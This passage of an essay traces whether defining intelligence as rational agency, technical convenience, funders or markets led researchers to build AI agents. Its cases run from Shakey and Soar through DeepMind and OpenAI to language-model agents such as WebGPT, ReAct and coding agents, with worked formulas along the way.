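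Similar wording doesn't prove that the drafters took their ideas from the textbook, since environments and objectives are equally familiar terms in control theory. The link is clearer in a 2018 report by the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University. The report used Russell and Norvig's grid as its definition of AI, but it included all four cells, only one of which was rational action. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need a legal definition of artificial intelligence* (2015) used Legg and Hutter's definition instead, because it does not depend on a comparison with people.

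Most lawmakers followed none of these models closely. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel (2025) analysed 100 official definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would include a sundial, much as the textbook's definition of an agent includes a clock. Another third had not defined AI.

### Where the agent definition was the default

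The agent definition can fairly be called the default in introductory AI courses that followed Russell and Norvig closely, from the mid-1990s onwards. It was also the natural view in reinforcement learning, where every problem involves an agent and a reward, though even there researchers could use agents without defining AI in terms of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, says that Russell and Norvig give no precise definition of AI, and quotes all four types of definition from their grid without choosing between them.

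The claim that AI researchers as a whole shared the agent definition is too strong. Most of the researchers Krafft and colleagues surveyed in 2019 preferred an ideal standard to a human one. That view is weaker than the agent definition, and about a third of those surveyed did not hold even that. In machine learning, which produced most of the decade's best-known systems, the concept of an agent was optional.

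The word "agent" has spread quickly since 2023, and a survey today might well find more support for the definition. But the recent publication counts mainly reflect interest in a type of system, and would be much the same if its builders had never thought about how to define intelligence.

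## Did researchers build agents before they could sell them?

By the late 1960s, researchers had a robot that sensed its surroundings, made plans and carried them out, decades before such machines earned much money. Revenue therefore cannot be the original reason for building agents. But this doesn't show that researchers built agents because they defined intelligence as rational agency. Military funders, technical convenience and ideas older than AI could also have led them to do so.

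### How to tell the causes apart

Four tests can help:

- Timing: did the agents come before the revenue, and did the definition come before the agents?
- Divergence: what did researchers build when the market wanted something else?
- Exposure: do people trained on the agent definition build more agents than other people with the same incentives?
- Stated reasons: what purpose did the builders and their funders give, preferably at the time?

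Timing and divergence are good at ruling out market demand, but they cannot show what motivated the work instead. A defence agency might pay for a robot that no customer wants, and that robot would pass both tests even if nobody involved had a view on what intelligence is. Researchers might also choose agents because they are technically useful. A game-playing program, for example, generates its own training data and receives a score without anyone labelling data.

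The definition and the systems might also have a common source. In the 1940s, Wiener and colleagues had already explained purposive behaviour in terms of a machine reducing its distance from a goal. If one reader of that work built a robot and another wrote a textbook, the two would resemble each other even though neither influenced the other.

Only the exposure test could isolate the definition's effect. Researchers' stated reasons are easier to find but less reliable, because people write proposals to please funders and, in interviews years later, tend to describe their careers as more planned than they were.

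The timing test rules out only current revenue. Market demand also includes revenue that investors expect, which needs a separate argument.

### Shakey and its funder

In November 1963 Charles Rosen, who led neural network research at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), wrote a memo proposing a mobile "automaton". It would combine pattern recognition with the reasoning programs that other laboratories were developing. Nilsson's *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) describes the campaign for funding that followed, which included many trips to the Pentagon. The group sent the Defense Department a proposal in April 1964. That November Ivan Sutherland of ARPA, the department's research agency (later renamed DARPA), issued a statement of work. SRI eventually won a contract that was large for its time, and the project started on 17 March 1966.

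The robot, Shakey, had a television camera, a laser range finder and whisker-like bump detectors. It moved around a set of rooms containing large boxes. In one test the researchers told it in English to block a doorway with a particular box. Shakey planned a route to the right room, met an obstacle the researchers had put in its way, and found another route. If a box slipped off its pushing bar, contact sensors detected this and Shakey moved back into position to push again. Shakey had an agent architecture, but its world was very easy because the researchers painted the boxes to suit its sensors and nothing changed unless Shakey moved.

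The project also produced A*, a method for finding the shortest route. A* gives each point n on a possible route a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the distance travelled to reach n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go, such as the straight line to the goal. The program explores the point with the lowest score first. Suppose one corner is 3 metres from the start and 9 from the goal, while another is 5 from the start and 6 from the goal. The scores are 12 and 11, so the program tries the second corner. If a box blocks the way from there and pushes the scores above 12, the program goes back to the first corner. Nilsson, Peter Hart and Bertram Raphael proved that A* always finds a shortest route if h never exceeds the true remaining distance. Companies later used versions of A* for driving directions and computer games, so an agent project can be useful even if nobody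 buys the agent.

Shakey easily passes the timing test. It was built almost thirty years before Russell and Norvig's textbook, so the textbook cannot have led to it. Nilsson also thinks practical robots of this kind would have needed much more research and better computers. The stated reason for building Shakey gives less support to the agent definition. The 1964 proposal was for machines that could perform "tasks that are presently considered to require human intelligence", which sets a human standard and does not mention goals.

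Goals came into Shakey through its design. When Nilsson worked out how the robot should keep trying after a setback, he drew partly on homeostasis, the way a body returns to a stable state after a disturbance. He also drew on a psychological model in which a person hammering a nail checks whether it is in, strikes it, and checks again until it is. Both ideas are older than the project, so Shakey is a good example of a common source.

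Shakey is also the clearest case of a public funder deciding what got built. DARPA turned towards applications in the early 1970s and declined to continue the project, which ended in 1972. The SRI group then persuaded the agency to pay for a "computer-based consultant" with more obvious military relevance. Nilsson describes this as largely a continuation of the Shakey work, with a person instead of a robot carrying out the plans. The researchers were disappointed and would have kept the robot. Their ideas about intelligence had presumably not changed, but they were now building an adviser instead of an agent.

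### Expert systems and Soar

The AI programs that companies bought in the 1980s were also advisers. An expert system stores specialists' knowledge, usually as hundreds of if-then rules, and applies it to a case. MYCIN, a research system from Stanford, used about 450 rules to diagnose blood infections, and Russell and Norvig report that it did considerably better than junior doctors. The first commercial success, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Du Pont had 100 expert systems in use, which saved an estimated $10 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

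The line between an adviser and an agent is slightly blurred. MYCIN used the doctor's answers to choose further questions, so it had some control over what information it got next. But it could not draw blood or give a drug, and R1 did not assemble the computers. Customers paid for answers that employees could act on.

Meanwhile, Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom were developing Soar, which Russell and Norvig call the best-known example of a complete agent architecture. Soar repeatedly proposes possible steps, selects one and applies it. When its rules do not determine which step to take, it creates a subgoal to choose one and saves the result as a new rule. The term "complete agent" fits later versions, which could also control robots, better than early ones, which mostly solved puzzles and similar problems inside the computer.

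Soar does well on the divergence test because Newell's group was working on one general design for all kinds of task, while companies wanted narrow systems full of specialist knowledge. The group did rebuild part of the R1 configuration software in Soar, but its aim was not to sell such software. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research supported the work, so public funding is a possible cause here too.

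Newell's purpose with Soar was to explain human thought. His 1990 book on Soar argued that psychology needed a single theory of the mind in place of many small ones. In Russell and Norvig's grid, this belongs under thinking like a human, which they leave to cognitive science. Soar might still look like the rational-agent definition put into practice, because Newell had also stated the principle that an agent selects actions it knows will lead to its goals in *The Knowledge Level* (1982). But Shakey's proposal and Newell's book both started from a human standard and led to agents, so researchers evidently did not need to define intelligence as rationality first.

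In this period DARPA funded both autonomous systems and tools to help people. Nilsson lists three major projects in its Strategic Computing Program, which began in 1983: an assistant for pilots, systems for managing battles, and autonomous vehicles. Only the vehicles were plainly meant to act for themselves. The agency's most celebrated return came from a planning tool called DART, which helped schedule up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo during the Gulf crisis of 1991. According to Russell and Norvig, DARPA said that DART alone more than repaid thirty years of investment in AI. DART produced plans for officers to carry out, much as the consultant had done after Shakey.

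The market for expert systems collapsed soon after 1988, when many companies failed to deliver what they had promised. Russell and Norvig date the renewed interest in "whole agents" from 1995, but the number of papers on software agents was growing before then. Interest in agents grew while the main commercial market for AI was shrinking. This is evidence that sales of AI products did not cause the interest, although another market was opening on the internet.

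### Software agents and the early web

*Fetch.ai* (Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues, 2025) traces the agents of the 1990s to two lines of research from the previous decade. One was distributed AI, in which several programs on a network divide a problem among themselves. The other studied how people use computers. A word processor waits for a click or a command, and researchers wanted software that would take the initiative, as a human assistant does. By the late 1990s they had built prototypes that handled email and arranged meetings. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen trace agents further back, to Carl Hewitt's Actor model of 1977, in which independent programs communicate only by sending messages.

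Research on agents began before the commercial web, but hopes of profit soon followed. In 1996 Hyacinth Nwana, a researcher at British Telecom, warned that any information-based organisation that did not invest in agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later Nwana and a colleague wrote that expectations had been too high. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen remark that the companies that did invest may have been the ones that harmed themselves.

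The company Firefly shows how a project could start with agents and end up selling something else. At the MIT Media Lab, Pattie Maes studied software agents that would help people with too much information. In 1994 Maes's group launched Ringo, which recommended music by comparing a user's ratings with other people's. In its simplest form, this method predicts that a user will rate an album at

r = Σ wⱼrⱼ / Σ wⱼ

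where rⱼ is the rating from listener j and wⱼ measures how similar that listener's taste is to the user's. If two listeners with weights of 0.9 and 0.3 gave the album 6 and 2, the prediction is (5.4 + 0.6) / 1.2 = 5. Maes and several colleagues founded a company on this technique in 1995. They first called it Agents Inc. and later Firefly, and Microsoft bought it in 1998. The research came before the company, so the case passes the timing test. But the part that found customers was a predictor, and the person still chose what to listen to.

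The DARPA Agent Markup Language (DAML) programme was meant to help software agents by making web pages easier for them to interpret. DARPA started it in 2000, when internet shares had already begun to fall. Most web pages were readable only by people, so an agent looking for a cheap flight could not easily tell a price from a date. DAML gave website owners a way to label such things and describe how they were related. Its researchers combined their language with a European one, and the result became the basis for OWL, a web standard, in 2004. As with Shakey, a public funder paid for work on agents without waiting for customers, and part of that work outlasted the original plan. Wooldridge and colleagues credit formal vocabularies of this kind with helping to produce knowledge graphs, the networks of facts that search engines use, though the agents themselves never caught on.

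Wooldridge and colleagues give several reasons for this failure. A user could not easily tell an agent everything that mattered. A human assistant booking a trip from London to Delhi would know not to save £10 by adding a nine-hour stop in Moscow, but a 1990s program would have needed an explicit instruction. Programs could also process little ordinary language, and personal computers were too slow for the best AI methods. Many platforms for building agents also did not fit the tools that software developers already used. The other reasons are hard to dispute, but three of the report's five authors have a commercial interest in this last one because they work for Fetch.ai, which sells such a platform.

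The 1990s are therefore a poor case for separating the definition's influence from the market's, because both encouraged work on agents. The decade is better evidence about technical usefulness. Agents had a popular textbook, enthusiastic researchers and willing investors, but they failed as products because they did not work well enough.

### DeepMind's games

DeepMind offers a better test because one of its founders had helped to write the agent definition. Shane Legg started the company in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, three years after publishing *Universal Intelligence* with Hutter. At the time, AI made most of its money by improving advertising, search and recommendations. A simple advertising system might rank advertisements by expected income:

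expected income = price per click × probability of a click

An advertisement that pays $2 per click and has a 3 per cent chance of being clicked earns an average of 6 cents each time it appears. One that pays $1 and has an 8 per cent chance earns 8 cents. Better predictions of clicks immediately brought in more money. A system that selects advertisements chooses what to show and may learn from the response, but it hardly needs to plan.

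DeepMind taught programs to play Atari games. *Book Review*, a post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, says the team wanted a challenge well beyond image recognition. *DeepMind*, a short profile on a Harvard site, reports that the company never tried to build a product before Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind is therefore a strong example of researchers building agents before they had a product to sell, and of their work diverging from image recognition.

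Its first well-known system, the deep Q-network or DQN, received only the pixels on the screen and the score. A neural network estimated Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s. After each move, training adjusted the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just earned, γ is the discount, and the second term is the discounted value of the best action in the new situation. If a move earned 1 point, the best next action had an estimated value of 5 and γ was 0.99, the target would be 5.95. A network that had estimated 5.5 would raise its estimate slightly. The same program, with the same settings, learned 49 different games.

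To compare results across games, Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* uses the score

100 × (DQN − random) / (human − random)

in which each term is the average score of that player. If random play earns 100 points, a professional games tester 1,100 and DQN 850, DQN gets 75 per cent. DQN beat that level on more than half of the games. The test closely resembles Legg and Hutter's measure, with 49 games in place of every computable environment and a human player to set the scale. Google Research calls DQN a "general purpose learning agent".

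The founders' stated reasons support the same conclusion. In O'Reilly's *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis says that "games are just our training domain" and that the aim is general algorithms for real-world problems. In an interview in Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*, Legg recalls that working on the definition made the idea of intelligence clearer, as both how well a system performs and "the breadth of performance". Because the choice of reference machine was never settled, Legg later took human abilities as a more natural target. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, this target is still an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people can.

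None of these remarks proves that the definition led to the Atari project. They date from years after the founding, and Legg was only one of three founders. Hassabis had designed video games professionally before studying neuroscience, which may be enough to explain why the project used games. Games were also convenient because they need little computing power, come with a score and can be restarted millions of times.

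Legg's definition of intelligence was compatible with DeepMind's programme, but it did not require starting with games. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Legg describes AIXI as an extremely good predictor with search and a reward signal added, and says that building the predictor therefore solves much of the problem. Patel points out that Legg's 2008 thesis mentioned testing intelligence by having a system fill in missing words in a text. A reader who accepted everything in the thesis could reasonably have begun by training a language model.

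DeepMind moved from Atari games to Go, and in March 2016 its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Google owned DeepMind by then, and the company mentioned practical uses more often. Google DeepMind (2016) wrote that it wanted to improve its agents and apply them in areas such as healthcare. CIO's *Google DeepMind advances AI with deep Q-network algorithm* quotes Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran imagining that people might ask the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. Such a trip planner would be a product for an agent, but they suggested it after DQN already worked.

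### OpenAI's environments

OpenAI provides the closest documented link between a definition of intelligence and a research programme. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's OpenAI unveils new virtual playground to train computers* puts its initial funding at $1 billion, though much of this was only pledged. The founding announcement described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

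Six months later, OpenAI (2016) published a list of technical goals signed by Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. They wrote that they needed a measure of intelligence to track their progress and focus their research, and chose how well an agent could "achieve its user's intended goal in a wide range of environments". Except for the mention of a user, this is almost exactly Legg and Hutter's definition, though the document does not cite them. OpenAI proposed to calculate the measure from games, robotics problems and language tasks in Gym, a toolkit for reinforcement learning that it had released in April.

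The list included three projects:

- a robot that could do basic housework
- an agent that could carry out complex tasks described in ordinary language and ask about anything unclear
- a single agent that could learn a wide variety of games

The founders said they chose each project for its potential to improve the measure. If this is true, the definition guided their research. They may instead have already liked robots and games and written a measure to fit, and nothing in the document rules that out. Still, a public statement from the time that names the definition as a criterion is better evidence than a later interview.

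In December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a platform on which an agent used a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. *Universe* (2016) describes a release with 1,000 Flash games, only 100 of which had reward functions. A neural network supplied the rewards by reading the score off the screen. After an hour of training, an agent won at a fast version of Pong by 17 points, while human players lost by 11. The release also included browser tasks, such as clicking a particular button or searching for a flight, and OpenAI suggested that agents might one day manage people's email and calendars.

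*Universe* was built partly to spur progress, and its designers hoped to repeat the success of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which the error rate of image classifiers had fallen from 28 per cent in 2010 to 3 per cent in 2016. Clark (2016), a member of OpenAI's staff, took the effort spent on *Universe* as a sign that environments and computing power now mattered more than fixed collections of data, in *Issue 19* of a newsletter. Someone could accept this argument from technical usefulness and still reject the agent definition. MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016) reports another motive, OpenAI's hope that more useful AI would gain wider acceptance.

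OpenAI's work on agents did not bring quick commercial success. In 2018 it dropped *Universe* in favour of a library of console games. Its largest success with agents was in Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI's five-player system learned mainly by playing against itself and beat the world champions in April 2019. The system had few obvious customers, although the researchers used the same learning algorithm to train a robot hand. OpenAI's first commercial product, released in 2020, gave customers access to GPT-3, a text predictor.

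### Were investors buying a distant market?

A sceptic can reply that all of this was commercial, because investors may fund a company with nothing to sell if they expect enough revenue later. Someone who thinks a company has a 1 per cent chance of becoming worth $50 billion might value it at $500 million today. Legg describes human-level AI as "economically transformative", because machines could then do much of the mental work that people are paid for. On this view, DeepMind's Atari player was an early step towards a very large market.

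The reply is probably right about some of the investment. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's history, reports that Peter Thiel was comfortable investing in DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in it. By late 2012 he thought further investment was too expensive and the idea too mainstream, as an investor looking for an underpriced opportunity would. The reply is less convincing about the founders. Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google's credible promise of computing power mattered more to Hassabis than the price.

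Expected profits can explain why investors paid for research on general AI, but not why the researchers spent the money on programs that played Atari and Dota. The distant market was for general intelligence, and a customer who wants cheap mental work does not care whether an agent or a predictor does it. The choice of agents needs another explanation, such as the definition of intelligence as rational agency, the technical attractions of games, or the founders' previous experience.

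OpenAI's example weakens the reply further, because donors to a nonprofit have no claim on its profits. They might still have expected to benefit in other ways. Microsoft, whose cloud service ran most of OpenAI's large experiments from late 2016, had an interest in selling computing power whether or not the experiments involved agents.

### Results, and the test nobody has run

| Case | Before revenue? | Against the market? | Stated reason | Main gap in the evidence |
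|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakey, 1966–72 | Yes | Unclear, as there was little AI market | Machines for tasks that need human intelligence | Whether SRI could have built it without ARPA |
| Soar, 1980s | Yes | Yes, companies wanted advisers | A theory of human thought | How far military funders shaped it |
| Software agents, 1990s | Partly, research came before products | No, investors wanted agents too | Help with email, schedules and the web | What researchers would have built without the web |
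| DeepMind, 2010–16 | Yes | Yes, revenue came from predictors | General algorithms for real problems | Reasons recorded at the founding |
| OpenAI, 2015–19 | Yes | Yes | A measure of goal achievement | Whether the measure came before the projects |

The table has no column for exposure because nobody seems to have run that test on any of these cases. Individual careers are suggestive at best. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had written his doctoral thesis under Richard Sutton, who defines intelligence by goals. But Silver also learned how to do reinforcement learning under Sutton, and people tend to use the methods they know. He may also have chosen Sutton because he was already interested in agents.

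A better test would use the fact that universities adopted Russell and Norvig's textbook at different times. Let A be the percentage of AI graduates who go on to build agents from departments that adopted the book, and B the percentage from departments that had not yet done so. With 1 for the years before adoption and 2 for the years after, the estimated effect of the book is

(A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

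Suppose A rises from 10 to 18 per cent while B rises from 12 to 15. The estimated effect of the book is then 8 − 3 = 5 percentage points. Subtracting the change in B removes the effect of anything that influenced all departments equally, such as the arrival of the web or a rise in salaries for people who could build agents.

Even this would leave some doubt. A department that had just hired several agent researchers might adopt the book because of them, and its students would have built more agents anyway. The book also teaches search, planning and reinforcement learning, so students could have been influenced by its algorithms rather than its definition of intelligence. Comparing courses that taught the same algorithms from different books would partly separate these two influences. The comparison would have to focus on the late 1990s and early 2000s, when enough departments still used other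 books.

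## Why were language models turned into agents?

The most capable general AI systems came from text prediction, though one might expect them to have come from work on agents if the agent definition had steered AI research. OpenAI's Dota 2 agents beat the world champions but could only play Dota 2. GPT-3, which came out a year later, could handle a wide range of tasks. Over the next six years, developers turned models like GPT-3 into agents, and the reasons they gave were mostly practical.

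### A browser for GPT-3

GPT-3 could not look anything up, so it answered from what it had learned in training and sometimes made things up. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI taught it to use a text-only web browser. At each step, a program showed the model the question, part of the current page and a summary of its progress. The model replied with a command, such as to search Bing, click a link, scroll or quote a passage, and the program carried it out. When the model finished searching, it wrote an answer citing the passages it had quoted.

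A model trained on ordinary text doesn't know the browser's commands, so the researchers collected about 6,000 examples of people using it and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. They also asked people to compare about 21,500 pairs of answers, and used most of these comparisons to train a second model to score answers. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

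P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores. If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time.

The researchers used the scores for reinforcement learning, with the same algorithm that had trained the Dota 2 system, and to pick the best of up to 64 generated answers. People preferred the best of 64 answers to those of the model trained only by imitation 68 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for answers from reinforcement learning. The researchers therefore left reinforcement learning out of the final version of WebGPT. People preferred its answers to those of the people who had demonstrated the browser 56 per cent of the time.

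Nakano and colleagues wanted a model to give accurate answers that people could check, because they thought such models might become one of the main ways people learn about the world. This reason for giving a model a browser does not depend on how intelligence is defined. OpenAI had already connected agents to a browser in 2016 with *Universe*. Unlike GPT-3, which could already read the page, those agents had to learn almost everything by trial and error.

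### Thoughts, actions and observations

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers from Princeton and Google, turned this kind of loop into a general method. It started from the observation that people combine reasoning with action. A cook who runs out of salt, for example, thinks of soy sauce, looks in the cupboard and changes the plan. Language models could already reason in words, and other systems used them to choose actions, but few combined the two.

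In their question-answering experiments, the model had three actions. It could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a word on that page, or finish with an answer. Suppose the question is how old Herbert Simon was when he won the Nobel prize. A run might go like this (the wording is invented):

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| I need his date of birth and the year of the prize. | search[Herbert A. Simon] | He was born on 15 June 1916. |
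| Now I need the year of the prize. | lookup[Nobel] | He won the prize in 1978. |
| The prize comes late in the year, after his birthday, and 1978 − 1916 = 62. | finish[62] | The run ends. |

The model writes the thoughts and actions. An ordinary program detects each action, carries it out, adds the result to the text and prompts the model to continue. The model is still predicting text, but the model and the program together have an agent architecture. The program can be very short, so turning a good enough model into an agent takes little work.

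Yao and colleagues describe the model as a policy:

π(aₜ | cₜ), where cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The context cₜ is the record of observations and actions so far. Legg and Hutter's policy uses the same kind of record, but with rewards included. *ReAct* adds language to the available actions. If A is the set of ordinary actions and L is the set of all possible pieces of text, the agent chooses from A ∪ L. Writing a thought is therefore also an action, but it changes only the context.

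The notation in *ReAct* comes from reinforcement learning, but the main experiments didn't use that method. Yao and colleagues gave PaLM, a Google model, a few worked examples and let it continue the pattern. The model had no utility function and calculated no expected values, so *ReAct* used the agent's loop without the maximising that makes an agent rational in the textbook's sense.

The results were mixed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions that require several facts and on a fact-checking test.

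| Method | Questions | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reason only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Act only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| Reason and act (ReAct) | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Best combination of ReAct with repeated reasoning | 35.1 | 64.6 |

In a sample of failures on the questions, the model that only reasoned had invented something in 56 per cent of cases, while ReAct never had. But 47 per cent of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16 per cent of the other model's, and ReAct sometimes got stuck repeating the same step. Its gains were much larger in a text game about household chores, where its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems trained on many examples.

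*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that the gains in such games came from worked examples that closely resembled the task, rather than from mixing thoughts with actions. Small changes, such as using synonyms in the examples, could spoil the gains. This weakens the claim that ReAct makes a model better at planning, but it doesn't affect the simpler reason for using a loop, which is that a model has to see the result of one search before it can choose the next.

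### What the new agents inherited

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) explicitly links language agents to older agent research. It describes them as the latest models applied to "the existing field of agent design", and cites Russell and Norvig for that field. Its framework, CoALA, borrows heavily from Soar. CoALA has a working memory for the current situation, long-term memories for facts, skills and past events, and the same cycle as Soar of proposing, choosing and carrying out actions.

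They justify the borrowing with an analogy. Soar runs on rules that say what to do when certain conditions hold, much like one of Newell and Simon's rules for a thermostat: if the temperature is below 70 °F and the furnace is off, turn it on. A language model takes a text X and continues it with some text Y, so one can write it as a rule with a probability attached:

X → X Y, with probability P(Y | X)

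Programmers had to write many of Soar's rules by hand and describe the world in logical terms, which limited where it could work. A language model learns its "rules" from text and accepts any situation described in words. However, *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) points out that CoALA has no set procedure like Soar's for turning a solved problem into a new rule.

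CoALA is better evidence of shared ideas than of influence. It appeared after WebGPT and ReAct, and one of its purposes was to organise existing agents. Sumers and colleagues also write that training on internet text "unexpectedly" made models useful for acting in interactive environments. If researchers had trained text predictors in order to get agents, this result would probably not have been unexpected.

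The people involved are a more direct connection. In 2020, Shunyu Yao, who later worked on both ReAct and CoALA, was already studying language models that choose actions. John Schulman, who worked on WebGPT, had earlier led the work on the reinforcement-learning algorithm it tested. Both knew how to build agents before they had a capable enough language model to build them from. Their work on language-model agents could equally reflect a belief about intelligence or the methods they had learned.

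### From AutoGPT to teams of agents

In March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, a video-game developer outside the large laboratories, took the next step by releasing AutoGPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The user gave it a goal, and the program had the model break the goal into tasks, carry them out using web searches and files, and decide what to do next. Richards wanted a model that could work on a long task without a person prompting it at every step. AutoGPT attracted enormous interest within weeks, but it often repeated the same steps without making progress.

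A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a task has a fixed number of steps and one mistake ruins it.

| Success rate at each step | Whole task, 10 steps | Whole task, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A model that is right 95 per cent of the time makes a good chatbot, because the user can ignore the occasional bad reply. The same model nearly always fails as an agent on a 50-step task. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the table underestimates how often they succeed, but it shows how a modest improvement in the model can make the same loop useful.

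*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) timed human professionals on a range of tasks and used those times as the tasks' lengths. The length of task that the best AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months over six years, a more than thousandfold increase.

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. OpenAI's *Universe* had used the same arrangement eight years earlier. Anthropic did this because much modern work happens on computers, and a model that could use ordinary software would not need a special tool for each job. At first Claude completed about 15 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, while people completed over 70 per cent.

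Coding agents were the first to become a large business. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with its Codex agent in May. A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them, runs the program and uses error messages to decide what to change. Programming suits a language model because nearly all of the work is reading and writing text. Automatic tests also show quickly whether a change works, and developers can use the same tests to reward the model during training.

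By 2026 people were running several agents at once. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at the same time. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem were an extreme case. People use several agents mostly for speed, since one person can assign multiple jobs and have them done in parallel.

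### Paying for finished work

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could remain a tool, like Google Maps, which scores many routes, displays the best, and lets the driver decide whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that people really want to reach their destination without driving, not to get good advice about a route.

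Branwen adds that a person who has to approve each step becomes a bottleneck. Suppose a model takes nine minutes to draft a software change and a programmer takes one minute to approve it. If the model becomes ten times faster, the job takes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 minutes instead of ten. Approval now takes more than half the time, and no improvement in the model can bring the total below one minute. As the model gets better, a company gains more by removing the approval, provided that mistakes are not too expensive.

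The economist Kevin Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, observes that older machine-learning systems needed specialists and data for each task. Chatbots removed that requirement but still need frequent human help. Agents need less specialist work, task-specific data and human help, so AI can spread to a much broader range of work. Bryan discusses the example of telling an agent to set up a web shop with $100,000 and earn $1 million.

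Customers have been willing to pay for agents. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reports that the company's revenue grew about 14-fold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. 许's *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that link the growth to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By these estimates, Claude Code writes over 7 per cent of all code changes submitted to GitHub, the main site for sharing software. The annualised revenue that Anthropic added each month rose from $3 billion in January 2026 to $11 billion in March.

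Anthropic's pricing gives it a strong reason to prefer agents. SemiAnalysis estimates that 75 to 85 per cent of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much text customers' programs send to and receive from its models. A person asking a chatbot for advice may use a few hundred words, whereas an agent can work for hours, rereading files and test results. A customer who moves from advice to agents therefore pays more, even at the same price per word.

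Investors have supplied money on a similar scale. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. The company had a reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), but most of that came from revaluing financial instruments as its own value rose. Mowshowitz gives a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the period. By the end of October, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion, and it had committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*).

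These totals do not separate agents from chatbots, and only the estimates about Claude Code directly link the growth to agents. The revenue also came too late to explain how language models began to be turned into agents, since WebGPT, ReAct and AutoGPT all appeared before agents earned much. Expected revenue may have mattered earlier. The startup Adept raised $65 million in April 2022, six months before *ReAct*, to build models that operate software.

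Bryan expects the economic benefits of agents to lag well behind what they can do. A farmer in 1885 might have foreseen driving to market and lighting the kitchen with electricity. The tractor and the electric water pump mattered far more, but they needed new implements, mechanics, power grids and often larger farms. Similarly, a company that lets an agent negotiate with suppliers has to decide who signs the contract and who is liable for it. Coding agents avoided much of this delay because a programmer could start using one alone, as office workers had with chatbots. This is probably one reason agents succeeded in programming first.

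### "Agent" as a sales label

Some of the apparent demand for agents is demand for products with that label. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner accused many companies of "agent washing", or relabeling existing chatbots, assistants and office automation as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI really did. Bent complained the same year that the term had lost its usefulness. Bryan notes that many people in Silicon Valley were calling 2025 "the year of the agent".

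Companies were already calling their products agents in the 1990s, when Firefly, which sold recommendations, started out as Agents Inc. The label can attract customers and investors without changing how a product works, so counts of "agentic" products exaggerate how many companies have adopted an agent architecture. Claude Code does have an agent architecture, because it observes, acts and observes again. Revenue from coding agents is therefore better evidence of demand for agents than the number of companies that claim to sell them.

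### Do systems that act also learn better?

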